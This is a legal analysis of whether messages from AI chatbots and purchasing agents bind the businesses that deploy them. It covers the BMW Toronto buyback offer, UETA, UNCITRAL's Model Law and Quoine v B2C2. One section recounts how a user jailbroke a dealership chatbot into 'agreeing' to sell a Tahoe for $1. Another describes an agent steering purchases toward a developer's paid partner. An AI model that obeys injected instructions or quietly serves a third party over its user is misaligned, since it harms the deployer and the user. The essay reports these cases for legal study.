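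Nothing in the reported messages made the price depend on an inspection. The dealer already had the car for diagnosis, so Giacomelli could reasonably assume that the price took its faults into account. Otherwise, a seller usually has to treat a texted figure as an estimate, because used-car buyers normally want to see the car first. It is less clear whether the deal depended on paperwork. Someone had to pay off the lender and transfer the car, and the parties might have seen the documents as a record of their deal or as the deal itself. The texts could have bound the dealer on their own only if the documents were a record.

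### The unregistered salesperson and the missing signature

The dealers' association also argued that the chatbot was not registered as a salesperson with OMVIC, the province's regulator of car dealers, that existing law had no provision for it, and that there was no signed written contract "as required by Ontario law". These three arguments do not depend on the order of the messages. They are weaker, and the association itself calls them "fancy defences".

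Section 20 of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* allows an individual and an "electronic agent" to form a contract. The Act defines that term to include a program that responds to messages without a person reviewing the response. If the formal quote existed and a human consultant sent it, Giacomelli would not need section 20, because a person would have made the offer.

The signature requirement is in the dealer regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 333/08* (2008). Dealers must ensure that the parties sign when a dealer sells a new or used car to a customer, and similar rules cover leases. The rules on trade-ins apply when the customer is also buying or leasing a car. Giacomelli was only selling one, and those sections do not cover a dealer who simply buys a car from its owner. Even if they did, the regulation places the duty on the dealer, so it would be strange if the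 dealer could escape a bargain because it failed to get a signature. TC Walker Lawyers list the contracts that Ontario generally requires in writing, such as guarantees and some dealings in land, and an ordinary car sale is not among them.

The lack of registration does not show that a customer should have ignored what Quinn wrote. The Government of Ontario's code of ethics for dealers, *O. Reg. 332/08* (2008), makes a registered dealer responsible for the truth of statements made "by or on behalf of" it and requires it to use its best efforts to prevent error. That wording seems to cover a chatbot's texts to customers, whether or not the chatbot could ever register. A breach of the code is a disciplinary matter and would not create a contract.

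### When a price should give the mistake away

If Giacomelli had answered the first text with "accepted", the dealer would have needed to rely on unilateral mistake. In the standard English example, *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the sellers of hare skins had negotiated with Hartog over a price per skin, as was usual in the trade. Their written offer quoted similar figures per pound. There are about three skins to a pound, so the offer was roughly a third of the price they had discussed. Hartog accepted, the sellers refused to deliver, and he sued for damages.

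Hartog lost. Mr Justice Singleton found that Hartog could not reasonably have supposed that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention, and that he had in fact known it was a mistake. The document was clear and complete, and would not have seemed absurd to a person outside the trade. But Hartog knew about the earlier talks and the custom of pricing by the skin, which revealed the mistake. The case therefore applies the objective theory as much as it limits it, because the test is still what the words conveyed to a reasonable person who knew what the recipient knew.

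The mistake must also be about the terms of the deal, not just about whether it is a good one. A dealer who decides to pay $27,162.79 because a mechanic has underestimated the repairs has made a bad bargain but is still bound by it. The doctrine covers BMW Toronto's mistake, as Shadbolt described it, because nobody at the dealership had chosen that price. The loan balance had replaced the real figure, much as "per pound" had replaced "per skin".

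The dealer would still have had to show that Giacomelli knew this, or should have. The offer exceeded $20,000 by $7,162.79, or about 36%, which is far less than the discrepancy in *Hartog*. The $20,000 figure also came from the dealer, while it was trying to get out of the offer. Used cars have no single market price. An owner may have seen similar cars advertised at retail prices well above what a dealer would pay, and may know that dealers sometimes pay more when they are short of stock.

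In Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the magazine's editor, Todd Phillips, writes that "anyone with basic used-car experience might have caught" the mistake. This is a fair criticism of how the dealership supervised its chatbot, but it does not show what a funeral director should have noticed. Hartog, by contrast, was a merchant in the skin trade. Phillips also reminds his dealer readers that their human staff regularly overpay for cars. If so, a seller who receives a generous offer has no strong reason to suspect a mistake. Giacomelli did have some reason to suspect one, since he knew that his car needed expensive repairs.

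The match with the loan is better evidence for the dealer than the size of the offer. A valuation would hardly ever equal a customer's debt to the cent, so Giacomelli had to realise that the figure came from his loan and not from an assessment of his car. It is less clear that he should have realised it was a mistake, because a dealer may well offer to take a car and clear the loan, especially for someone it hopes will buy the next car there. Quinn's message presented the figure in that way, with nothing owing and nothing paid out, which gave the match an innocent explanation. If Quinn had instead written "our appraisers value your car at $27,162.79", the coincidence would have needed explaining.

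Giacomelli's conduct, like Lucy's, is evidence of what he believed. People who suspect that the other side has made a mistake tend to accept quickly, before anyone notices, but Giacomelli asked for more. That suggests he believed he was in an ordinary negotiation, although he may also have been testing how far his luck would go. His reply probably lost him a contract, but it is also some of his best evidence against a charge that he took advantage of a mistake.

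A court would probably have held the dealer to the price if Giacomelli had accepted at once. But fairly small changes in the facts would change the result. If a service adviser at the dealership had told him that morning that the car was worth about $20,000, he would have been in much the same position as Hartog.

### The one-dollar Tahoe

In December 2023 the technology entrepreneur Chris Bakke tried out the ChatGPT-powered chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California. He first instructed it to agree with everything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies". Then he wrote that he needed a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and had a maximum budget of $1. The chatbot agreed to the deal and added the ending he had dictated. A new Tahoe, a large SUV, cost more than $50,000. Bakke posted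 the conversation online, where it drew millions of views. The dealership took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car.

Judged by its words alone, this was a much clearer commitment than anything Quinn sent. The chatbot named the model, agreed to the price and called the result legally binding, whereas Quinn only said a number was reasonable. It still would not bind the dealership, because manifest meaning depends on everything the recipient knew about how the words came about, as well as on the words themselves. Bakke knew that he had written the "legally binding" phrase himself.

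The American case on offers too absurd to accept is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999). PepsiCo ran a promotion that let customers exchange points for prizes such as T-shirts and sunglasses. Its television commercial ended with a teenager landing a Harrier jump jet at his school, with a caption listing the jet at 7,000,000 points. The rules let people buy missing points for ten cents each, so John Leonard sent in 15 points and a cheque for about $700,000 and demanded the jet, which cost around $23 million.

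Judge Kimba Wood ruled for PepsiCo without a trial. She held that an advertisement of this kind is generally not an offer, and that no reasonable person could have thought this one seriously offered a military aircraft. She also found no signed writing of the kind that New York law requires for a sale of that size. The point about advertisements would not help Chevrolet of Watsonville much, since its chatbot was answering one customer about one purchase. The point about seriousness applies almost exactly. Leonard offered about 3% of the cost of the jet, while Bakke's dollar was less than 0.002% of the price of a Tahoe.

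Judge Wood said that Leonard's own belief did not matter, because she could decide the case solely on what a reasonable person would have understood. But a claimant must also have believed that the offer was serious, as in *Lucy v. Zehmer*. Bakke would fail on this point too, because he told the chatbot to agree to ridiculous things and could not then claim that its agreement convinced him the offer was serious.

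The requirement of actual belief matters more when the price is plausible. If Bakke had given the same instructions and then asked for the Tahoe at $48,000, a stranger who saw only the last two messages might think the dealer had agreed to a good discount, and the *Leonard* argument would be weak. But Bakke would still know that the chatbot was following his own order to say yes. A customer who reached $48,000 by ordinary haggling would have a much better case, even though the final message might be identical. A customer who really did expect a Tahoe for a dollar would meet the requirement of belief but still lose, because no reasonable person would share that belief.

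Jalopnik similarly contrasts the Chevrolet chatbot, which Bakke had tricked, with Quinn, which made its offer "of its own accord". A test based on the deployer's intent would miss this difference. Shadbolt said that nobody had programmed Quinn to negotiate contracts independently, and Chevrolet of Watsonville surely didn't want its chatbot to sell cars for a dollar. Both dealers would therefore avoid being bound for the same reason, even though Giacomelli had asked an ordinary question and received a believable answer. Under the objective theory, the Tahoe deal fails at the outset, while the BMW offer has to be taken seriously and, if it fails, does so because of the counter-offer.

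### Does it matter that Quinn was a machine?

Giacomelli said he did not know he was texting with AI. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* reports that the chatbot never identified itself as one during the conversation. It had a human name and referred to "the team" as a colleague would. A reasonable person in his position would therefore have thought that a member of staff had written the texts, and the dealer could hardly argue that he should have allowed for the weaknesses of software it had not disclosed.

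If the seller had known that Quinn was automated, he would have read some of its messages differently. The match with the loan balance would have seemed more suspicious, because most people have seen a computer put the right number in the wrong place, but they would expect a salesperson to know the difference between what a car is worth and what its owner owes. He would also have given less weight to "Sounds reasonable," since chatbots are known for agreeing with people. But a price from a machine can seem more final than one from a person, since people don't wait for a manager to confirm the amount at a parking meter or an online shop. The seller might have assumed that the dealer had connected Quinn to a pricing system and was willing to pay whatever price it produced.

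So how a reasonable person would read an agent's message probably depends more on what people know about the agent's role than on whether it is an AI. BMW Toronto has since said that only human employees will present buyback offers and that it will make sure customers know when they are dealing with AI. If Quinn's first text had explained that only a salesperson could make an offer, the $27,162.79 would have looked like a preliminary figure, whether a person or a program had sent it. Bakke knew he was dealing with a chatbot, which is why he thought of giving it instructions.

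In the European Union, Giacomelli would have had a right to be told about the AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. A text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" would probably not fall under that exception. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

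This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A dealer that licenses a ready-made chatbot may therefore not be the one in breach. Article 50 also does not specify what happens to a contract when the notice is missing. A court in Munich or Paris hearing a case like Giacomelli's would have to turn to national contract law and work out what he could reasonably have understood from texts that appeared to come from a person.

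## Statutes that treat a machine's acts as its user's

The Ontario statute that would have allowed Giacomelli to make a contract with Quinn has an American counterpart that is a year older. The American drafters had online bookshops and automatic reordering in mind, and they wanted to stop people from escaping a contract on the ground that a computer had made it. The few lines they wrote now cover AI agents as well.

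### The American rule

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), published by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999, is a model law for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The section also covers contracts between a person and a machine, such as a shopper's purchase on a website. The Act defines an electronic agent about as broadly as Ontario's statute does, so the definition easily covers an AI agent that answers a firm's email.

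In their official comment on section 14, the drafters reject the argument that machines cannot form a contract because nobody intended one at the time. They write that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". One of their examples is a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer whenever the information it receives falls within preset limits. Nobody at either firm knows about a particular order, but each firm has decided beforehand which orders to place or accept.

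The carmaker's programming is a fairly complete record of what the carmaker wants, but an AI agent's programming is not a fairly complete record of what its user wants. The manufacturer in the brackets example might therefore argue that intention flows from programming, that its manager told the agent to pay $8, and that it never intended to pay $9. This argument probably fails. The comment is meant to defeat a defence based on missing intention, so it would be odd to derive a new defence from it. The drafters also mentioned the machine's use as a source of intention, and the manufacturer used its agent by connecting it to the company's email and letting it answer a supplier.

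Section 9 of UETA also attributes a message to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comment, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which the drafters regard as a tool. The message's effect is determined separately, from "the context and surrounding circumstances" and other law. Section 14 likewise leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. UETA therefore makes the email about the brackets the manufacturer's own statement, but a court still has to decide what a reasonable supplier would have understood by it.

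The drafters thought that programs might come to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" during the Act's useful life, and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. But they justified holding the user responsible by arguing that a tool has no will of its own. That argument is easier to accept for a reordering system than for an agent that bargains. Hoffman reports that the contracts scholar James Toomey calls this kind of attribution a fiction that needs its own justification.

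The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Hoffman treats this as the same rule as UETA's, but it is narrower, because it applies only if some other law attributes the agent's action to that person. The difference matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA; states that adopt the 1999 text may apply it in place of the federal rule. A supplier suing over the brackets in New York would need another source of law, probably the common law, to attribute the agent's action to its user.

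### A person's slip and a machine's

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with machines. Suppose a shopper wants 100 napkins, types 1,000 into a shop's website, and the site takes the order without letting her check it. She can undo the purchase if, on learning of the error, she promptly tells the shop that she did not mean to be bound, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not used or benefited from them. The shop cannot exclude this right in its terms. It can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen, as the drafters hoped shops would.

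The rule does not help the same shopper if her AI agent misreads her request and orders 1,000. UETA's drafters call this a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake. They protected people because a machine may ship the goods before anyone can correct a slip, whereas two humans would have more time. But the shop's machine ships just as quickly when another machine places the order, so the same reason applies to the AI agent's error.

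The shopper might instead mistakenly type 1,000 in her instruction to her own agent, which then orders that number. A person made this error, but not while dealing with the shop's machine, so section 10 probably doesn't apply and she would again have to rely on the law of mistake.

Another part of section 10 is more useful to businesses, because it applies to errors by people and machines alike. If two firms agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, the firm that followed it can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by doing the same. For example, a buyer and a supplier could agree that their systems will exchange a second confirmation for any order above 500 units. If the supplier's system skipped this step and shipped a mistaken order for 5,000, a buyer that had followed the procedure could refuse to be bound by the order.

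### An order for 10,000 boxes of gloves

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. The text, published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025), covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems whose outputs are unpredictable. It attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from what it does. Nobody can deny attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

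An optional article deals with unexpected actions. Suppose a veterinary clinic tells its AI agent to reorder 100 boxes of gloves, the agent orders 10,000, and the supplier accepts. The order is the clinic's act because the clinic used the agent to buy gloves, and the lack of human review does not make the contract invalid. But if the clinic's country has adopted the article, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the clinic "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the supplier "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the clinic did not expect it.

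The test of what the clinic could have expected is objective, and it depends partly on what the clinic knew about the system. If the agent had placed correct orders for two years, the clinic would have had little reason to expect one that was a hundred times too large. Its position would be much weaker if the agent had added zeros to two other orders that month, or if the agent's provider had warned of the problem.

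The supplier's knowledge depends on what it could see. If the clinic had always bought about 100 boxes a month, 10,000 would last it more than eight years, and anyone who looked at the account would suspect a mistake. If the clinic was a new customer and the supplier also served large hospital groups, the order could look routine. The supplier's knowledge is harder to determine if its own software accepted the order and no employee saw it. The Singapore courts faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*.

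If the clinic meets both conditions, the supplier cannot hold it to 10,000 boxes, but the article does not replace the order with one for 100. A court would have to reach that result by interpretation, much as the majority in *Mannai* read the wrong date as the right one. That would be easier if the supplier knew the clinic's usual quantity.

Because the clinic has to meet both conditions, a supplier that noticed the error and kept quiet could still enforce the order under the optional article alone if the clinic should have expected its agent to misbehave. In *Hartog*, by contrast, the buyer lost because he knew that the sellers had made a mistake. But the article leaves other rules of law in place, so the clinic could still rely on the ordinary doctrine of unilateral mistake.

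An American court would probably consider much the same facts. Under section 10 of UETA, the law of mistake would apply to the clinic's case, and the clinic would need to show that it did not bear the risk of the error and, usually, that the supplier had reason to know of it. This similarity helps explain why the article is optional. During the drafting, some thought a separate rule unnecessary and possibly harmful to established national law. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with unexpected outputs. The clinic's case supports that view, at least in countries with a well-developed law of mistake.

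### What European law adds

The European Union has no general rule for attributing an AI agent's messages to a person. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, explain that the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow contracts by electronic means and regulates parts of the ordering process. The directive leaves attribution to national law. National courts can usually attribute a message to the person who deployed the agent, because their rules on representation and on the outward meaning of statements do not require a human to have reviewed each message. Countries differ more on what happens when the agent gets a price or quantity wrong.

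Laws also differ on which transactions an agent can enter into. German commercial law, for example, prevents a general commercial agent from selling the principal's whole business or its land, but a private limit on a company director's power has no effect on outsiders.

Hacker and Holweg would extend a similar approach to AI agents across the EU. An agent would bind its deployer by default, and the deployer's internal limits would affect only counterparties who knew or should have known about them. The manufacturer's $8 limit would therefore matter only if the supplier had reason to know of it. The proposal is close to the objective theory, although it comes from a different legal tradition.

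They combine this with a list of transactions that no AI agent could conclude, or could conclude only with extra safeguards. The list might include sales of core assets and commitments above a set value, such as €1 million, depending on the sector. They propose it partly because outsiders can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads. A fixed threshold would protect a deployer from a ruinous order, but it would also defeat the claim of a seller who honestly and reasonably believed that the buyer had approved a purchase of €1.2 million. Fewer sellers would be harmed this way if agents stated the limits of their authority in a form that the seller's software could check.

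The European Law Institute, a body that drafts model laws, has 2025 model rules for consumers' digital assistants that attribute an assistant's acts to the person who uses it, with some limits. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that businesses could put in their own contracts, but the institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

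### Whose act, and what it means

All of these rules attribute a machine's message to a person. UNCITRAL separates this attribution from liability and from the message's other legal consequences. If a clinic's agent writes "put us down for 100 boxes if the price holds", the rules treat the clinic as the author, but the supplier may still wonder whether the message is an order, a conditional order or a request to reserve stock. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* lists other questions that remain after a court has settled identity and authority, including which terms govern, what counts as acceptance and when the contract forms.

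UNCITRAL's working group also considered how to establish what a party intended or knew, since contract law sometimes depends on it. One suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, an approach close to the American comment on programming and use. The group left the matter to judges, partly because national rules vary so much. The Model Law therefore treats the clinic as the author of the order but provides no way to determine what the clinic intended or knew.

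Attribution can also fail altogether. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes "orphan" agents whose deployer has died, dissolved, hidden its identity or never existed as a legal person. A supplier that deals with such an agent may have nobody to sue, even if the agent's message was clear. The paper proposes letting agents trade only if they are registered and tied to an identifiable person, which would settle attribution before the first order.

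### Why courts may borrow from agency law

Agency law developed for people who act on behalf of others. Software is not a legal person, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law. Courts had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems when Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) was published. But judges can use it as an analogy, since it also deals with how to divide the risk when an intermediary does something its principal did not want.

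Actual authority is harder to apply to software than some other doctrines of agency law, because it usually depends on what the agent reasonably believed its principal wanted. A court would have to replace the software's belief with something else, perhaps what a sensible employee would have understood from the same instruction. If the clinic told its agent to "keep us stocked with gloves", such an employee would feel free to choose a delivery date but would not buy eight years' supply.

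Apparent authority creates less difficulty, because it doesn't depend on the agent's state of mind. But an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. If the clinic's agent writes "I'm authorised to buy equipment", the seller must still point to something the clinic did, such as giving the agent a purchasing address or paying for similar earlier orders.

This limit shows where agency law and the statutes may give different results. Suppose the clinic uses its agent to buy everyday supplies, and the agent orders a $90,000 X-ray machine. If the agent is only a tool, the order is the clinic's act, and the clinic must persuade a court that the seller should have noticed a mistake, which could be difficult because vets buy X-ray machines. If a court borrows the idea of apparent authority, the seller must first show that the clinic led it to believe the agent could buy expensive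 equipment. The clinic may well win if the seller relied only on the agent's messages, although giving the agent access to the clinic's email could count against it.

Simon Chesterman, whom *Governing AI Agents* quotes, argues that agency law stops being useful just where AI becomes most autonomous and opaque, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Treating the agent as a tool avoids that gap in liability, but it may be too hard on a deployer whose agent does something far outside its job, so a court might prefer to use both approaches. The statutes do not rule this out, since UETA keeps the existing rules of attribution and UNCITRAL did not intend its Model Law to displace the law of agency.

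Another possibility, suggested by Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), is to treat the customer as the principal and the company that provides the AI agent as the legal agent. A court would then look at how the provider's authority was communicated to third parties, including any disclaimers and industry standards. A company is already a legal person, so this approach avoids having to treat software as one. But it makes the provider a participant in every glove order, and most providers would presumably reject that role in their terms of service.

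### Twelve thousand purchases in a weekend

Ratification also doesn't require looking inside the agent, because it concerns what the principal does after the deal. Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, use it in an example of a dispute they expect. A company gives a purchasing agent broad authority, and over one weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that requires the company to indemnify the suppliers, or cover certain of their losses. On Monday, the company's staff receive the goods and pay the invoices as usual.

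Some of the suppliers may not need ratification. If the company led them to believe that its agent could settle the terms of a purchase, apparent authority could bind the company to the clause from the moment the agent accepted. Ratification matters most if the clause is so unusual that a reasonable supplier would have doubted the agent's power to accept it, because the company's conduct on Monday could then make up for the missing authority.

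It is hard to settle what the company knew, because its staff knew that the goods had arrived but nobody had read the clause. Hoffman thinks a defence of "I didn't know" would conflict with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which people cannot benefit from deliberately avoiding the facts. That argument would be strong if the system had warned the company on Monday morning that the terms were abnormal and a manager had dismissed the warning, but it is weaker if there was no warning. Firms use purchasing agents so that employees need not read 12,000 contracts, and it isn't obvious that this ordinary reliance on software amounts to deliberately avoiding the facts. Courts could decide that it does, because otherwise the firms that checked least would have the best defence.

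If the company discovers the clause on Wednesday, it normally cannot keep the goods and reject only the indemnity, because ratification covers the whole transaction. To reject the contract, it would have to stop paying, refuse further deliveries and offer to return what it still has. It cannot return parts already built into products, and shutting down production to preserve a legal argument may cost more than the clause. A human buyer might have made the same mistake in three or four contracts before a colleague noticed.

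The repetition also makes lawsuits more attractive. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports that McCormack and Hoffman expect class actions over errors replicated across thousands or even millions of transactions. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their advice to build rules and records for such deals before courts have to improvise. The association has a business interest in that advice because it administers disputes outside the courts. Still, the example relies on an ordinary configuration error and an old legal doctrine, so it requires little speculation about the technology.

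### Developers as shadow principals

Each example so far has had one principal with one set of wishes. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that this picture leaves out the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Their influence over an agent is extensive and persistent but incomplete, and users often cannot see it. She calls these companies shadow principals because they continue to shape the agent's actions while it purportedly acts for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

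Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that computer scientists try to ensure that an agent does what its programmer wants and no more, while the law is concerned with what the principal wants. The two can conflict. Suppose a user wants the lower price, but an agent chooses a $450 item over a $425 one because its developer has a deal with the seller. If a human buyer had taken a secret payment from the seller, the principal would usually have remedies for disloyalty and might be able to cancel the purchase. With an AI agent, the developer benefits but may not be anyone's legal agent, and the software that made the choice owes no duties. Lee thinks agency law lacks adequate tools for this kind of case, and she wants to adapt the doctrine rather than abandon it.

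A developer can update a model overnight and change how thousands of customers' agents negotiate the next morning, without any of those customers giving a new instruction. A purchasing manager also brings outside influences to her work, having learned her habits from a business school and two former employers, but nobody calls them her principals. Unlike the developer, they stopped shaping her habits before she took the job, and she can set those habits aside when her employer tells her to.

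Lee's argument makes the American comment on programming and use harder to apply. The carmaker in UETA's example controlled both, so a court could look for one intention behind its orders. UNCITRAL notes that its earlier texts also assumed that the parties, or someone acting for them, programmed or operated the systems. The Model Law instead assumes that parties may use systems run by third parties and have little control over them. *AI Agents are not ready* describes an arrangement involving even more parties, with trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shaping what an agent does.

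Under the manager's instruction, the price for the brackets would be $8. But the developer may have trained the model to be agreeable and to finish its tasks, and the company that built the purchasing software may have told it to avoid losing stock to other buyers. Together these influences could produce "agreed, 1,000 units at $9" even though nobody chose that price. A court looking for the intention behind the email would first have to decide whose intention counts, and might find that nobody's intention matches the words.

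The supplier doesn't need to resolve this. UETA and the Model Law both attribute the email to the manufacturer, which can pursue the developer separately if the model was defective and their contract allows it. Shadow principals therefore seem to strengthen the case for reading the email as a reasonable supplier would, except when the supplier helped create the influence. A supplier that had paid the developer to make the agent favor its $450 item could hardly claim to have believed that the agent's choice reflected only what the buyer wanted.

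## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

When the clinic's agent mistakenly orders 10,000 boxes of gloves, much depends on whether the supplier knew of the mistake. But the supplier's software might accept the order while everyone there is asleep, and it isn't obvious that software can know anything. Singapore courts addressed this problem twice in a dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a firm that traded on it. The Singapore International Commercial Court decided *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* in 2019, and the Court of Appeal decided *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* in 2020.

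### A password change and a price of ten bitcoin

Customers used Quoine's exchange to swap one cryptocurrency for another. Quoine also traded there, through a program that collected prices from four other exchanges and placed orders to buy and sell. Quoine's chief technology officer estimated that the program accounted for about 98% of market-making, which means keeping offers open so that other users have someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program lost its outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade bitcoin for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Quoine had disabled the alert that would have reported the failure, so nobody there noticed for six days.

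B2C2 traded by program too, and its co-founder Maxime Boonen had written almost all of the code. The program set its prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that there might one day be too few orders for the program to keep running, so he gave it a fallback price. For sales of ether, this was at first a number close to infinity, later the equivalent of about 50 bitcoin, and then 10 bitcoin from June 2016. He wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody took it. In April 2017 an ether cost about 0.04 bitcoin, so the fallback was about 250 times the market rate.

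By late evening on 19 April, few orders remained on the exchange. As a result, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, Pulsar Trading Capital and a Mr Tomita, no longer had enough collateral. As their loan terms allowed, the system began buying ether for them at the best available price to repay the loans. It paid 0.03949 bitcoin per ether in Pulsar's first purchase, then used up Quoine's own leftover orders at up to 0.04233 and bought from other traders at up to 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 pm, B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, and the system bought it because nothing cheaper was left.

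B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.4. At the prices its own software used, $50 per ether and $1,200 per bitcoin, it received about $3.7 million for some $15,500 of ether. Pulsar had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but Quoine's system did not check balances and debited more than 3,000. The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal judges counted 13, although their totals are identical. Perhaps one figure counts B2C2's orders and the other counts the separate matches that filled them.

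At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued.

### Why Quoine could not simply cancel

Quoine's terms stated that once it had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". In its defence, Quoine relied on a risk statement posted on its website in March 2017, which warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that this warning never became part of the contract. It appeared in what looked like a summary of risks, and nothing on the site indicated that it changed users' terms. Quoine may well have meant the warning as a new term, but it had not made that apparent to the people it wanted to bind. That September, Quoine adopted an express right to reverse abnormal trades.

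That left Quoine to argue mistake. B2C2's contracts were with Quoine's customers, Pulsar and Tomita, but the Singapore Court of Appeal assumed without deciding that Quoine could rely on their mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party merely should have known, a court may set the contract aside, but only if that party also acted unconscionably.

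### The majority's rule: ask the programmer

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender. He reasoned that when a court needs to know the intention or knowledge behind a machine's actions, it should look to the person who made the machine work that way. For B2C2's program, that person was Boonen. Quoine had also argued that the programmer's knowledge mattered, but it lost when the judge applied that rule.

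Four of the five appeal judges agreed with Thorley. Both sides' programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. No human was involved on either side when the contracts formed, so the majority traced each program's output back to the person who had programmed it.

They also held that a court considers what the programmer, or whoever runs the program, knew at any time from the writing of the code until the contract forms. If Boonen had discovered on 17 April that Quoine's program was down and had left his own running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted against B2C2. What he realised on the morning of 20 April did not count, because the contracts had already formed.

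The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judgment. They argued that a programmer cannot know about a mistake nobody has made yet, so any firm could protect itself from the doctrine by trading through software. The majority replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. Their test is whether he knew, or should have known, that his offer would "only ever" be accepted by someone who was mistaken, and whether he meant to exploit that.

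The words "only ever" make this hard to prove. Boonen thought a sale at 10 bitcoin was unlikely, and he would have been aware that somebody's error could cause one. But he had not thought through the other possible causes, and he knew these currencies were extremely volatile. He therefore did not believe that every buyer at that price would have to be mistaken.

Quoine had tried to show that Boonen was less innocent than this. Its expert noticed that B2C2's program would send out the very high selling price but not the matching very low buying price. He also thought that lowering the fallback to 10 bitcoin made the exchange less likely to reject it, and suspected that after Quoine's program failed on 13 April, B2C2 had changed its code to exploit the failure. Boonen explained each point, and Thorley believed him after two experts had examined the software and the lawyers had questioned Boonen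 at length. Thorley called the fallback price opportunistic but "in no respect sinister".

The majority also rejected the defence because Pulsar and Tomita had made no mistake about a term. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the system did that. Their only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, much as the buyer in *Smith v Hughes* was wrong about the age of the oats. Thorley had taken the opposite view. The majority's argument would leave very little room for mistake whenever someone tells a program to pay the best available price, because whatever the program pays is then the price that person ordered.

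B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, but the appeal judges rejected its further claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. Thorley had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because bitcoin's price had risen so far, and had left the amount of compensation to a later hearing.

### Lord Mance's dissent: ask what a trader would have seen

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine set the trades aside. He asked whether any reasonable trader on the exchange who knew what had happened could have explained it as anything but a gross error. B2C2's own email suggested that no such trader could have. Boonen testified that, after checking for faults, he had thought something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Mance doubted that he had believed this for more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and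 could see that nothing like that had happened.

Mance objected that the programmer test means judging a price in the abstract, long before the trade, and so ignoring the state of the market at the time. The surrounding circumstances are usually the best evidence of a mistake, as they were in *Hartog*. On 19 April 2017, nothing in the market could explain why one ether should suddenly cost 10 bitcoin. Mance added that a mouse eating through a cable could have led to the same trades without anyone being to blame, and he thought the law should be able to deal with that too.

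The majority answered that the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Imagining what they would have agreed to on a trading floor would give them that right anyway. Certainty also matters in practice to a market maker, which may sell on one exchange what it has just bought on another. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin.

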